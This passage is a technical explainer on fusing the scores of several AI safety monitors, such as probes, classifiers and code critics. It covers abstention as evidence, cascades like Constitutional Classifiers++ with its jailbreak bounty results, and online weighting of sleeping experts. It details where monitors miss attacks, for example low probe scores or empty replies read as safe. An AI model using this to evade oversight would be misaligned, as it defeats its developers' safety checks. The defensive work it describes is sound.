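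To estimate the ratios, the developer runs the monitor on labelled conversations, sorts its outputs into a few ranges and compares how often each range occurs. For the code critic, the result might look like this:

| Critic's output | Share of harmful conversations | Share of harmless conversations | Likelihood ratio | Natural log of the ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silent (no code) | 60% | 90% | 0.67 | −0.41 |
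| Score below 0.2 | 20% | 6% | 3.3 | 1.20 |
| Score from 0.2 to 0.6 | 12% | 3% | 4 | 1.39 |
| Score above 0.6 | 8% | 1% | 8 | 2.08 |

Even a score below 0.2 is evidence of harm here. A low score means the critic found little wrong with the code, but the critic only gives a score when the assistant writes code, which happens in 40% of the harmful conversations and 10% of the harmless ones. The likelihood ratio of 3.3 is a factor of 4 for the critic giving any score, multiplied by 0.83 for the score being low.

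For a monitor with finely graded scores, the developer can instead fit a curve that predicts harm from the score, then divide the predicted odds by the odds of harm in the labelled data to get the likelihood ratio. Skipping the division causes large errors. Attacks made up 62% of the training examples for the Gemini probes, or odds of 1.63. If a probe calibrated to that mix gives a score of 0.9, or odds of 9, the likelihood ratio is 5.5. In traffic where one conversation in 1,000 is harmful, the same score means the probability of harm is about 0.5%.

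Combining scores is also better than combining yes-or-no verdicts. *Decision Fusion in Wireless Networks* (Abdelkader, Al-Dweik and colleagues, 2026) surveys the same problem for networks of sensors, which often report a single bit to save power and bandwidth. Combining one-bit reports generally detects less than combining full scores, especially when the signal is weak. Monitors running beside a language model can send full scores with almost no extra overhead.

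### Adding up the evidence

Let $H$ mean that the conversation is harmful, and let $o_i$ be the output of monitor $i$, which is either a score or silence. By Bayes' rule, the odds of harm after seeing all the outputs are the odds beforehand multiplied by the likelihood ratio of the whole set of outputs. Suppose the monitors are conditionally independent, meaning that among harmful conversations one monitor's output gives no information about another's, and likewise among harmless ones. Then the ratio of the whole set is the product of the separate ratios, and taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

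$$\ln\frac{P(H \mid o)}{P(\neg H \mid o)} = \ln\frac{P(H)}{P(\neg H)} + \sum_{i\ \text{speaks}} \ln\frac{P(o_i \mid H)}{P(o_i \mid \neg H)} + \sum_{i\ \text{silent}} \ln\frac{P(i\ \text{silent} \mid H)}{P(i\ \text{silent} \mid \neg H)}$$

Suppose one conversation in 1,000 is harmful. The biology classifier flags 60% of harmful conversations and 0.2% of harmless ones, and the critic behaves as in the table above. The classifier flags a conversation and the critic is silent:

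| Step | Factor | Odds of harm | Probability of harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | | 1 to 999 | 0.1% |
| Biology classifier flags | 0.6 / 0.002 = 300 | 300 to 999 | 23% |
| Code critic is silent | 0.6 / 0.9 = 2/3 | 200 to 999 | 17% |

A combiner that ignored the critic's silence would stop at 23%.

*Optimal Data Fusion in Multiple Sensor Detection Systems* (Chair and Varshney, 1986) derives the best way to combine fixed detectors that each give a yes-or-no verdict. *Distributed Detection and Estimation in Wireless Sensor Networks* (2013) writes the rule as a sum of one weight per detector. A "yes" adds the log of the ratio of the detector's detection rate to its false-positive rate, and a "no" adds the log of the ratio of its miss rate to its true-negative rate. For the biology classifier, a flag adds 5.70 and the absence of a flag adds −0.91. A flag from a specialist with few false positives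 is therefore much stronger evidence than the absence of one.

The detectors can measure quite different things. *Active Authentication on Mobile Devices* (2015) used Chair and Varshney's rule to check whether a phone was in its owner's hands, based on writing style, app use, web browsing and location.

### Estimating the weight of silence

Sensor-network engineers have studied silent sensors for decades because sending a message drains the battery. *Censoring sensors* (Rago, Willett and Bar-Shalom, 1996) proposed that each sensor transmit only informative observations. If the sensors are conditionally independent, it is best for each one to stay silent when its likelihood ratio falls within a single interval, much like the abstention band in Chow's rule. The receiver can still learn from a silent sensor. *Quickest Change Detection with a Censoring Sensor in the Minimax Setting* (2014) treats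 "nothing sent" as one more symbol in the sensor's alphabet. *Fusing Censored Dependent Data for Distributed Detection* (He and Varshney, 2015) sums the probabilities of all observations that would have kept the sensor silent, once assuming that the target is present and once assuming that it is absent. For independent sensors, the ratio of these two sums is the silence term in the formula above.

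A monitor can be silent for several reasons, and each needs its own ratio. In the first section's example, the share of harmful conversations rose from 1% overall to 20% when the probe was unsure. That implies a ratio of about 25, so this kind of silence is strong evidence of harm.

A random crash has a ratio of 1, but many failures aren't random. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (Leong, 2026) tested reasoning models as monitors with a limit on how many tokens they could write. Under a tight limit, a model can use all its tokens for hidden reasoning and return an empty reply, which the software reads as a default score. At 16 tokens, o3, o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro returned no valid scores on 100 prompts. Half of o3's replies contained a valid score at a limit of 46 tokens for simple harmless prompts, but a set of harmful prompts prepared as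 attacks needed 117 tokens to reach the same rate. At a limit between the two, an empty reply would be evidence of harm. The test doesn't separate the effect of harmful content from that of prompt length, but either way Leong recommends treating empty replies as failures instead of safe abstentions.

When a monitor's silence depends on the topic, it is easy to count the same evidence twice. Biology conversations seldom contain code, whether or not they are harmful. Suppose 95% of the harmful ones and 95% of the harmless ones contain none. Once the biology classifier has flagged a conversation, the critic's silence then has a ratio of 1, and the right answer in the worked example is 23%. The 17% is correct only if the critic is silent at the same rates in biology conversations as in the rest of the traffic. A developer can avoid the error by estimating the silence ratios separately for each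 topic.

Conditional independence can also fail because monitors make the same mistakes, which a later section covers. *Optimal Data Fusion of Correlated Local Decisions in Multiple Sensor Detection Systems* (1992) extends Chair and Varshney's rule with correlation coefficients for every group of detectors, but this requires more than a million coefficients for 20 detectors.

### What common rules do with silence

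Many systems use simpler rules. Take the hospital script from the first section, on which the biology classifier abstained, the cyber-misuse probe gave 0.7, the critic 0.1 and the general judge 0.3. Suppose that, in conversations about computer security, the critic's 0.1 has a ratio of 1 and the judge's 0.3 a ratio of 1.5. The probe's 0.7 has a ratio of 100, and the biology classifier's silence adds nothing once the topic is known. If a score above 0.5 counts as a flag, the rules give these results:

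| Rule | Treatment of silence | Result for the hospital script | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any monitor flags | Same as "no flag" | Flagged | False positives accumulate |
| Majority of those speaking | Left out of the vote | Passed, two votes to one | Poorly informed monitors can outvote the competent one |
| Maximum score | Ignored | 0.7 | Scores need a common scale |
| Sum of log-likelihood ratios | Has its own weight | 13% | Assumes conditional independence |
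| Trained combiner | An input value with a learned weight | Depends on the training data | Needs many labelled harmful examples |

Under the thresholds from the previous section, a 13% chance of harm would send the script to a reviewer.

The simplest rule is to flag whenever any monitor flags. This suits monitors that cover different problems, since a virology monitor's flag should count even if the cybersecurity monitor doesn't flag. *JurEE not Judges* (Nasrabadi, 2024) describes a set of small classifiers for a bank's chatbot, each covering one type of risk, such as attacks on the system or signs that a customer is vulnerable. Each classifier gives a probability, and the operator can set a separate threshold for each risk.

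The opposite rule, which flags an input only when every monitor flags it, is useful when the monitors raise false positives on different inputs. *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) combined a monitor that reads a language model's internal features with a handwritten grammar rule. Requiring both to flag an input removed all the false positives without losing any detections, although the grammar rule had been tuned to the sentence patterns used in the test. The rule is dangerous with abstaining specialists because, if an abstention counts as disagreement, any specialist can block a correct flag outside its own domain.

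**Majority vote among non-abstaining monitors.** Three monitors can beat one on both misses and false positives. Suppose each independently misses 20% of harmful inputs and flags 1% of harmless ones. A majority vote then misses 10.4% and flags 0.03%. With only two such monitors, flagging an input when either one does cuts misses to 4% but doubles false positives. Requiring both to flag it cuts false positives to 0.01% but raises misses to 36%. Thomopoulos, Viswanathan and Bougoulias (1987), in *Optimal Decision Fusion in Multiple Sensor Systems*, likewise found that combining yes-or-no verdicts can improve on the most reliable sensor once there are at least three sensors.

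A vote of this kind gives the same ranking as the log-likelihood sum only if the monitors are independent and equally reliable. Abdelkader and colleagues note that the number of votes needed has to change if some verdicts are missing. Two flags out of three are stronger evidence than two out of ten, and if only one specialist gives a verdict, that verdict always decides the vote.

**Maximum score.** Applying one threshold to the maximum score is the same as using the "any monitor flags" rule with that threshold for every monitor. It therefore has the same problem with false positives, and a single overconfident monitor can dominate the result.

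**Weighted log-odds.** Developers often average log-odds instead of adding log-likelihood ratios. If the same monitors score every input, the two methods can rank inputs identically, because dividing every total by the same number doesn't change the order. If the number of monitors giving a score varies, the rankings can differ. Three monitors that each report a ratio of 10 give a combined ratio of 1,000 when their logs are added and 10 when they are averaged, while one monitor reporting 10 gives 10 under either method. Most real sets of monitors fall somewhere between full independence, where the sum is right, and exact duplication, where the average is right.

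**Trained combiner.** A logistic regression can learn the weights directly. If $r_i$ is 1 when monitor $i$ speaks and 0 when it is silent, and $z_i$ is its log-odds score, the model is

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = a + \sum_i \big( r_i\,(b_i z_i + d_i) + (1-r_i)\,c_i \big)$$

where $p$ is the probability of harm. The weight $c_i$ is for silence, $d_i$ is for speaking at all, and $b_i$ is for the score. In practice the developer fixes either $c_i$ or $d_i$ at zero, since only the difference between them affects the result. Because the regression fits all the weights together, it can reduce the weight of a monitor that repeats what another one reports. More flexible models can also learn that the critic's silence means less in a biology conversation.

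The drawback is that this method needs a lot of data. If each of four monitors can be returning a score, outside its domain, unsure or failed, there are 256 combinations, and a training set with a few hundred attacks will contain no harmful examples of most of them. Abdelkader and colleagues also warn that low training error does not establish the false-positive rate for a new population of sensors. For the same reason, a developer who narrows the biology classifier's domain changes what its abstentions mean and has to refit the combiner.

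### How false positives accumulate

Suppose 20 monitors each flag 0.1% of harmless conversations, independently of one another. The chance that at least one of them flags a given harmless conversation is

$$1 - (1 - 0.001)^{20} \approx 2\%$$

In the stream of 10,000 conversations a day, that is about 200 false positives instead of 10. If 10 conversations a day are harmful and the monitors catch all of them, fewer than one flag in 20 is correct.

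Real monitors' false positives aren't independent. As Leong notes, the combined rate can lie anywhere between the highest single rate and the sum of all the rates, which here means between 0.1% and 2%. For specialists, it is usually near the top of that range. If their domains don't overlap, no two flag the same harmless conversation, and the combined rate equals the sum.

To guarantee a combined false positive rate of 0.1% however much the monitors' false positives overlap, the developer can limit each monitor to a twentieth of that rate, or 0.005%. Stricter thresholds miss more attacks, and such a low rate is hard to verify. By the formula in the previous section, certifying one monitor at 0.005% with 95% confidence takes about 60,000 harmless test cases with no false positives. Testing the whole set together takes only about 3,000 to certify the combined decision at 0.1%, and the developer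 can then give a larger share of the permitted false positives to the monitors that catch the worst harms.

Testing the whole set also reveals interactions that separate tests miss. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, put seven safeguards, any of which could block an exchange, around the open-weight model Vicuna-7B. Based on separate tests of the safeguards, the full system was predicted to refuse 60% of harmless test prompts, but it refused 83%. One likely reason is that some safeguards alter the prompt before it reaches later ones. Both figures are far higher than ordinary traffic would produce, because the test prompts included harmless requests written to resemble harmful ones. However, Alotaibi and Ahmed had set the safeguards with adjustable thresholds to block only 1% of a separate collection of general instructions, so a threshold that blocks little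 of one kind of harmless text may block much more of another.

### Ranking conversations when interventions are limited

A review team that can read only a few conversations a day needs to know which to read first. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, flagging the conversations with the highest likelihood ratios catches at least as many harmful ones as any other rule with the same false-positive rate.

The biology classifier and the code critic show why. If they are conditionally independent, with the same rates as before, their outputs combine in four ways:

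| Biology classifier | Code critic | Share of harmful conversations | Share of harmless conversations | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flags | Speaks | 24% | 0.02% | 1,200 |
| Flags | Silent | 36% | 0.18% | 200 |
| Doesn't flag | Speaks | 16% | 9.98% | 1.6 |
| Doesn't flag | Silent | 24% | 89.82% | 0.27 |

Suppose the team has time to read 0.1% of harmless conversations, or about ten a day. Reading everything in the top row uses 0.02% and catches 24% of the harmful conversations. Using the remaining 0.08% on a random selection from the second row catches another 16%. Using it on the third row instead would catch about 0.1%. The likelihood ratio measures how much harm the team finds for each harmless conversation it reads, so the team should always start with the highest ratio available. With finer scores there are many more rows, and the team rarely needs to select at random within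 one.

The ranking doesn't depend on the base rate, since changing the base rate multiplies every conversation's odds of being harmful by the same factor. A developer who doesn't know whether one conversation in 1,000 or one in 100,000 is harmful can still rank conversations correctly and set the threshold from the false-positive rate on harmless traffic. *Active Authentication on Mobile Devices* sets its threshold this way because the ideal threshold depends on the base rates and on how serious each kind of error is, and this information is unavailable in practice.

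If each monitor can send only a yes or a no, it too should decide by applying a threshold to the likelihood ratio. Viswanathan and Varshney's *Distributed Detection With Multiple Sensors* reviews the proof for conditionally independent sensors.

The lemma treats all harmful conversations as equally bad. If missing a request for help with a biological weapon is a thousand times worse than missing a phishing email, the team should rank conversations by expected harm instead. The lemma also assumes that the ratios are known, but the highest ratios are the hardest to estimate because they depend on outputs that almost never occur in harmless traffic. The top row of the table covers about two of the day's 9,990 harmless conversations, so an estimate from a single day's labels could easily be half or double the true ratio.

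### Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers++

The best-documented fixed-weight combination in AI oversight is Constitutional Classifiers++, which Cunningham and colleagues at Anthropic published in January 2026. It is designed to stop jailbreaks that extract help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The name comes from the "constitution", the written rules about permitted and forbidden content that Anthropic uses to generate training data.

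The original version, from 2025, had one classifier for prompts and another for replies. According to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, it cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%, but it added 23.7% to computing costs and refused an extra 0.38% of harmless queries. Cunningham and colleagues then made three changes:

1. They replaced the prompt classifier and the reply classifier with a single "exchange classifier", which reads the reply together with the prompt. This cost 50% more.
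2. They put a smaller classifier in front of it, so that only about 10% of traffic reached the larger one. Together with more efficient models and software, this cut the cost by a factor of 5.4. The small classifier still had to read everything and accounted for 77% of what remained.
3. They replaced the small classifier with a linear probe on the activations of the model being protected, which costs almost nothing to run.

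The probe scores the exchange as the model writes its reply. It reads activations from every layer and smooths its score over neighbouring tokens, so that one odd token can't trigger it. If the score passes a threshold, the exchange goes to a classifier fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5. The final score is a weighted average of the two log-odds scores:

$$z_{\text{final}} = 0.55\, z_{\text{probe}} + 0.45\, z_{\text{classifier}}$$

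If the probe gives 3 and the classifier gives −1, the final score is 1.2. The classifier lowers the final score, but the probe's score still counts. In the Gemini cascade from the previous section, the second model's output would have replaced the probe's score.

The classifier abstains on every exchange that the probe doesn't escalate. These abstentions need no separate weight, because they depend only on the probe's score and so add no information to it. But, as in the Gemini cascade, the system still misses harmful exchanges with low probe scores.

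#### Why a probe and a classifier work well together

Cunningham and colleagues compared pairs of monitors on about 7,000 exchanges from people who had tried to jailbreak the models, none of whose exchanges had been used in training. They set each combination's threshold to refuse 0.1% of conversations in WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations. The probe alone let through about 1.4% of attacks, almost matching the classifier based on Haiku 4.5. Averaging their scores worked substantially better than using either alone, but averaging the Haiku classifier's scores with those of a smaller classifier was only modestly better than using one of them.

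To explain the difference, they measured how similarly each pair of monitors ranked the jailbreak attempts. The probe's ranking matched the Haiku classifier's less closely than the smaller classifier's did. This supports the idea that the probe picks up different signals, although two monitors can rank attempts differently overall and still miss the same attacks. The improvement in detection is more direct evidence that the probe and the Haiku classifier complement each other.

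Cunningham and colleagues chose the weights for each pair to minimize successful attacks on the same test set they used to report results, which somewhat favored the combinations. The bias is probably small, since each pair had only one weight to tune and equal weights did nearly as well for the probe and the Haiku classifier. The production weights, 0.55 and 0.45, are also close to equal. If a combination works well over a broad range of weights, choosing complementary monitors matters more than tuning the weights precisely.

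#### Results on real traffic and against attackers

From December 1, 2025 to January 1, 2026, Anthropic ran the system on Claude Sonnet 4.5's production traffic without letting it block anything. The probe escalated about 5.5% of exchanges, and the combined score flagged 0.05%. In the stream of 10,000 conversations, that would be 550 escalations and five flags, so the second stage cleared more than 99% of the exchanges that reached it. Some of the flagged exchanges may have been real attacks, so the false-positive rate could be lower than 0.05%.

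For each design, Anthropic also paid people to look for jailbreaks that worked on eight dangerous questions. A "high-risk vulnerability" was an attack that got answers to more than five of them with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

| Design | Relative computing cost | High-risk vulnerabilities | Attack queries | Vulnerabilities per 1,000 queries | Production traffic flagged |
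|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt classifier and reply classifier | 100 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then large one | 27.8 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

The final system used about a fortieth as much compute as the exchange classifier alone, and Anthropic estimates the added compute at roughly 1% for Claude Opus 4 traffic. Its flag rate is much lower than the original system's 0.38%, but slightly higher than those of the two intermediate designs.

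The evidence that the final system is harder to break is weaker. Attackers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on it and found one high-risk vulnerability, which took 30 hours. If the final system were only as robust as the two-classifier cascade, attackers would find an average of 1.7 vulnerabilities in 198,000 queries, and there would be a 48% chance of their finding one or none. Even if it were no better than the first design in the table, that chance would be about 12%. The protected model also differed between tests, and Anthropic changed the rewards and replaced four of the eight questions partway through the series. The results suggest that replacing the small classifier with a probe didn't make the system easier to break, which is impressive given the saving.

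No attacker in the paid program got all eight questions answered at half the unprotected model's level of detail. The same was true of the two-classifier cascade, but experts outside the program used automated tools and considerable effort to find "universal" jailbreaks for it, which consistently work on most of the target questions in a domain.

#### Other ways to spend a limited budget

The same additive approach can work inside a single probe. *Beyond Linear Probes* (Oldfield, Torr and colleagues, 2025) starts with a linear probe's log-odds score and adds terms for interactions between activations only while the score remains uncertain. On harmful prompts, this performed about as well as always computing every term, with only slightly more compute than the linear probe. Cunningham and colleagues also point to work by Hua and colleagues (2025) on the best ways to combine several monitors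 under a limit on cost.

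## Learning the weights from outcomes

Setting fixed weights requires a large set of labelled conversations, and the weights go out of date when the traffic or the monitors change. A combiner can instead start with equal weights and adjust them whenever a reviewer establishes whether a conversation was harmful. For each monitor, the algorithms in this section guarantee that the combined score does almost as well as that monitor's own score on the inputs that monitor scores. This guarantee holds for any sequence of inputs and outcomes, but it has significant limits, which the next section explains.

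The basic algorithm treats every score as a probability of the same outcome, so the builder first has to convert scores such as the code critic's into that probability, using a base rate and the likelihood ratios from the previous section.

### SBayes step by step

The simplest algorithm is SBayes, which Freund and colleagues adapted from ordinary Bayesian averaging. Each of $N$ monitors has a weight $p_i$, and the weights add up to 1. Each round has four steps:

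1. A set $E$ of monitors is awake, and each monitor $i$ in $E$ gives a score $x_i$.
2. The combiner averages those scores in proportion to the monitors' weights:

$$\hat{y} = \frac{\sum_{i \in E} p_i x_i}{\sum_{i \in E} p_i}$$

3. The combiner learns the outcome $y$, which is 1 for harmful and 0 for harmless.
4. The combiner updates the weight of each awake monitor and leaves the other weights alone:

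$$p_i^{\text{new}} = \begin{cases} p_i\,\dfrac{x_i}{\hat{y}} & \text{if } y = 1 \\[2ex] p_i\,\dfrac{1-x_i}{1-\hat{y}} & \text{if } y = 0 \end{cases}$$

A monitor gains weight if it gave the actual outcome a higher probability than the combined forecast did, and loses weight if it gave a lower one.

Suppose a biology classifier, a cyber-misuse probe and a code critic start with equal weights. Over two rounds, the weights change like this:

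| | Biology classifier | Probe | Critic | Combined forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting weights | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | | |
| Scores in round 1 | 0.9 | 0.3 | asleep | 0.6 | Harmful |
| Weights after round 1 | 1/2 | 1/6 | 1/3 | | |
| Scores in round 2 | asleep | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.467 | Harmless |
| Weights after round 2 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 | | |

In round 1, the two awake monitors have equal weights, so the forecast is the average of 0.9 and 0.3, which is 0.6. The conversation turns out to be harmful, so the biology classifier's weight is multiplied by 0.9/0.6 and the probe's by 0.3/0.6. In round 2, the critic has twice the probe's weight, so the forecast is (0.2 + 2 × 0.6)/3, or about 0.467. This conversation turns out to be harmless. The probe's probability for that outcome was 0.8 and the combined forecast's was 0.533, so the probe's weight grows by half. The critic's probability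 was only 0.4, so its weight shrinks by a quarter.

Dividing by the combined forecast's probability keeps the awake monitors' total weight the same before and after each update, here 2/3 in round 1 and 1/2 in round 2. Without the division, the combiner would multiply the awake weights by probabilities, which are at most 1, and monitors would gain an advantage by abstaining. After round 1, the biology classifier would have a weight of 0.3, the probe 0.1 and the critic still 1/3. The critic would have the largest weight because it abstained, and its lead would grow with every further round in which it did so. *Online Learning with Automata-based Expert Sequences* (2017) gives the same reason for keeping the awake total unchanged, and describes the danger as overfitting to experts that have slept for many rounds.

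Weight therefore moves only between monitors that score the same input. If only the biology classifier scores an input, the combined forecast equals its score and its weight doesn't change, however wrong the score was. In the four-monitor stream from the first section, the general judge scores every input, so every specialist's score is compared with at least one other.

A builder also has to avoid scores of exactly 0 or 1. A monitor that gives 0 to a harmful conversation loses all its weight, and no later success can restore it. Limiting scores to a range such as 0.001 to 0.999 prevents this.

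### The theorem and its proof

To state what SBayes guarantees, let $u$ be any fixed set of benchmark weights that add up to 1. Write $u(E_t)$ for the total benchmark weight of the monitors awake in round $t$, and $L$ for log loss. Theorem 1 of Freund and colleagues says that for every sequence of awake sets, scores and outcomes,

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} u(E_t)\,L(\hat{y}_t, y_t) \;\le\; \sum_{t=1}^{T} \sum_{i \in E_t} u_i\,L(x_{t,i}, y_t) \;+\; \mathrm{RE}(u \,\|\, p_1)$$

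where $p_1$ is the set of starting weights. The last term is the relative entropy, a measure of how far the starting weights are from the benchmark:

$$\mathrm{RE}(u \,\|\, p) = \sum_i u_i \ln\frac{u_i}{p_i}$$

It is zero when the two sets of weights are identical and positive otherwise.

The proof follows the relative entropy from one round to the next. Only the awake weights change, so

$$\mathrm{RE}(u\|p_t) - \mathrm{RE}(u\|p_{t+1}) = \sum_{i \in E_t} u_i \ln\frac{p_{t+1,i}}{p_{t,i}}$$

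If the outcome is harmful, the ratio inside the logarithm is $x_{t,i}/\hat{y}_t$. Since log loss is minus the logarithm of the probability given to the outcome, the logarithm of this ratio equals $L(\hat{y}_t, y_t) - L(x_{t,i}, y_t)$. The same holds for a harmless outcome, with $1 - x_{t,i}$ and $1-\hat{y}_t$ in place of $x_{t,i}$ and $\hat{y}_t$. The fall in relative entropy is therefore

$$u(E_t)\,L(\hat{y}_t, y_t) - \sum_{i \in E_t} u_i\,L(x_{t,i}, y_t)$$

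Whenever the combiner does worse than the benchmark, the relative entropy between the benchmark and the combiner's weights falls by exactly the difference in performance. Adding up these differences over all rounds gives the total fall in relative entropy from $p_1$ to $p_{T+1}$. Relative entropy can't be negative, so the total fall is at most the starting value, which proves the theorem.

### Comparing the combiner with one monitor

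The most useful case puts all the benchmark weight on a single monitor $j$. Then $u(E_t)$ is 1 when $j$ is awake and 0 when it is asleep, so both sums count only the rounds when $j$ speaks. If the starting weights are equal, the relative entropy is $\ln N$, and the theorem becomes

$$\text{combiner's log loss when } j \text{ speaks} \;\le\; j\text{'s log loss} + \ln N$$

Per-specialist regret is at most $\ln N$. Each update multiplies $j$'s weight by the probability $j$ gave to the outcome divided by the probability the combiner gave to it, so $j$'s regret is exactly the logarithm of the factor by which its weight has grown. That factor is at most $N$, because the weight starts at $1/N$ and can never exceed 1.

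The two-round example confirms this:

| Monitor | Rounds awake | Combiner's loss | Monitor's loss | Regret | Growth in weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology classifier | 1 | 0.511 | 0.105 | 0.405 | × 1.5 |
| Probe | 1 and 2 | 1.139 | 1.427 | −0.288 | × 0.75 |
| Critic | 2 | 0.629 | 0.916 | −0.288 | × 0.75 |

The natural logarithm of 1.5 is 0.405 and that of 0.75 is −0.288. With three monitors, the limit is $\ln 3$, or 1.10, and the combiner's regret against the biology classifier is well below it. The combiner did better than the other two monitors on the rounds when they did not abstain.

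The limit is small and doesn't grow with the number of rounds. With four monitors, it is 1.39 whether there are 500 rounds or five million. A single score of 0.9 for a harmless conversation adds 2.30 to the loss. With the 59,731 specialists in Blum's largest calendar predictor, the limit would be only 11. Blum earlier proved a bound that didn't depend on the number of specialists, but it assumed that some specialists never made a mistake and that at least one of these was always awake.

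A builder who trusts some monitors more can start with unequal weights. The limit for monitor $j$ is then $\ln(1/p_{1,j})$. If the general judge starts with half the weight and three specialists share the rest equally, the limit falls to 0.69 for the judge and rises to 1.79 for each specialist.

### Comparing the combiner with a team

The theorem also covers benchmarks that spread their weight over several monitors. Suppose a team of $k$ of the $N$ monitors has exactly one member that makes a prediction on each input. With benchmark weight $1/k$ on each member, $u(E_t)$ is always $1/k$ and the relative entropy is $\ln(N/k)$. Multiplying the theorem's inequality by $k$ shows that the combiner's total log loss exceeds the team's by at most $k\ln(N/k)$.

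When the number of awake monitors in the benchmark varies, the theorem gives some rounds more weight than others. If the benchmark is half biology classifier and half probe, a conversation counts fully when both give an output, half when only one does, and not at all when both abstain.

The benchmark's loss here is the average of its members' losses. Using the loss of their average score instead would make the benchmark tougher. If two monitors give 0.9 and 0.3 to a harmful conversation, their average square loss is (0.01 + 0.49)/2 = 0.25, but the square loss of their average score, 0.6, is 0.16. For square loss, Freund and colleagues also give an algorithm that competes with the tougher benchmark. It updates each weight according to how much a small increase in that weight would have changed the combined loss.

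SBayes's forecast always lies between the lowest and highest awake scores, so if five independent monitors all give moderately suspicious scores, the forecast is only moderate too, whereas summing their log-likelihood ratios would give a higher one. A builder can get the benefits of both methods by adding the fixed-weight combiner from the previous section as another monitor that is always awake. If summing the evidence works well on the actual traffic, SBayes will shift weight to that combiner, and its total loss will exceed the combiner's by at most $\ln N$.

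### Giving sleeping monitors the combiner's forecast

Freund and colleagues also describe a general way to convert an algorithm designed for experts that never sleep. The converted algorithm applies the usual update to the awake experts as if they were the whole set, then rescales their weights to their previous total. The converted guarantee holds if the original was proved by tracking relative entropy as shown above.

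Another method works for a much wider range of algorithms. Whenever a monitor sleeps, the builder assigns it the combiner's own forecast. Every monitor then has a forecast on every round, so the builder can run an ordinary expert algorithm. A sleeping monitor's loss equals the combiner's, so those rounds add nothing to the regret against it. The ordinary regret against each monitor therefore equals its per-specialist regret, and any bound on one also applies to the other.

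This looks circular, because the combiner needs the sleepers' forecasts to compute its own. If the forecast is a weighted average and the awake monitors have total weight $P$, it has to satisfy

$$\hat{y} = \sum_{i \in E} p_i x_i + (1-P)\,\hat{y}$$

Solving for $\hat{y}$ gives $\sum_{i \in E} p_i x_i / P$, the weighted average of the awake specialists' scores, so the combiner can ignore the sleepers when computing the forecast. If the ordinary algorithm is Bayesian averaging, it multiplies each sleeper's weight by $\hat{y}/\hat{y}$ or $(1-\hat{y})/(1-\hat{y})$, which leaves the weight unchanged. The resulting algorithm is SBayes.

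*Efficient tracking of a growing number of experts* (2017) calls this the "abstention trick", and *MetaCURL* (Moreno, Brégère and colleagues, 2024) gives a short proof. Forecasters still use it. For example, *Contribution of expert aggregation to temperature prediction part II* (2025) assigns each sleeping expert the weighted average of the awake experts' forecasts.

Chernov and Vovk (2009), in *Prediction with expert evaluators' advice*, reached an equivalent result by setting both the sleeper's loss and the combiner's loss to zero, for the purpose of comparing those two, whenever the expert sleeps. Their algorithm extends the constant bound beyond log loss. Let $q_i$ be the awake weights rescaled to add up to 1. The combiner looks for a forecast $\hat{y}$ such that, for both possible outcomes $y$,

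$$e^{-\eta L(\hat{y}, y)} \;\ge\; \sum_{i \in E} q_i\, e^{-\eta L(x_i, y)}$$

A loss function is mixable if, for some positive $\eta$, such a forecast always exists. After the outcome, the combiner multiplies each awake weight by $e^{\eta(L(\hat{y},y) - L(x_i,y))}$. The inequality keeps the total weight from rising, so no weight can exceed 1, and the regret against each specialist is at most $(\ln N)/\eta$.

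For log loss, $\eta$ is 1 and the algorithm is SBayes. For square loss, $\eta$ is 2, which halves the limit, and the plain average is no longer the best forecast. With equal weights and scores of 0.9 and 0.3, any forecast between 0.559 and 0.575 satisfies the inequality, but the average, 0.6, does not. Another advantage of square loss is that a single mistake adds at most 1 to the total loss.

Chernov and Vovk also let each expert have its own loss function. A builder might judge the biology classifier by log loss, because its confident misses are so serious, and the code critic by square loss. Measured in each monitor's own loss, the combiner's regret against that monitor can be kept below $(\ln N)/\eta_i$, where $\eta_i$ is the value of $\eta$ for that loss. Each loss must be mixable and also "proper", meaning that the expected loss is lowest when the forecast equals the true probability.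 The method, called defensive forecasting, searches for a forecast that keeps the total weight from rising whatever the outcome.

A builder who can't choose between the two losses can use both for every monitor. Four monitors then count as eight experts, and the limits are $\ln 8$, or 2.08, for log loss and 1.04 for square loss. These are slightly higher than the 1.39 and 0.69 for a combiner built for one loss.

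### When the loss is a cost between 0 and 1

Oversight systems often have to act, and the natural loss then measures how bad the action was. Suppose each awake monitor recommends either blocking the conversation or letting it pass. Missing an attack has a loss of 1, blocking a harmless conversation has a loss of 0.01, and a correct decision has a loss of 0. The combiner picks one awake monitor at random, with probability proportional to its weight, and follows its recommendation. The combiner's expected loss is therefore the weighted average of the awake monitors' losses.

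For losses like these, no algorithm can keep the regret constant. Suppose both kinds of mistake cost 1 and two monitors always disagree, while the outcomes are coin flips. Over 10,000 rounds, any combiner makes 5,000 mistakes on average. The better of the two monitors, which is better only by luck, makes about 40 fewer on average. This difference is the regret, and it grows with the square root of the number of rounds.

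The standard algorithm is exponential weights. For specialists, it multiplies each awake weight by $e^{-\eta \ell_i}$, where $\ell_i$ is the monitor's loss and $\eta$ is a learning rate that the builder chooses, then rescales the awake weights to their previous total. The relative entropy proof still works, except that each awake round can now add up to $\eta/8$ to the regret. If monitor $i$ speaks on $T_i$ rounds, the regret against it is at most

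$$\frac{\ln N}{\eta} + \frac{\eta\, T_i}{8}$$

The best choice, $\eta = \sqrt{8 \ln N / T_i}$, gives a regret bound of $\sqrt{(T_i/2) \ln N}$, which is smaller for monitors that abstain more often.

A single learning rate is hard to choose when some monitors abstain much more often than others. Suppose the biology classifier abstains on all but 500 of 10,000 rounds and the general judge never abstains. The best learning rate is 0.149 for the classifier and 0.033 for the judge, and using either one makes the other monitor's bound more than twice as large as necessary.

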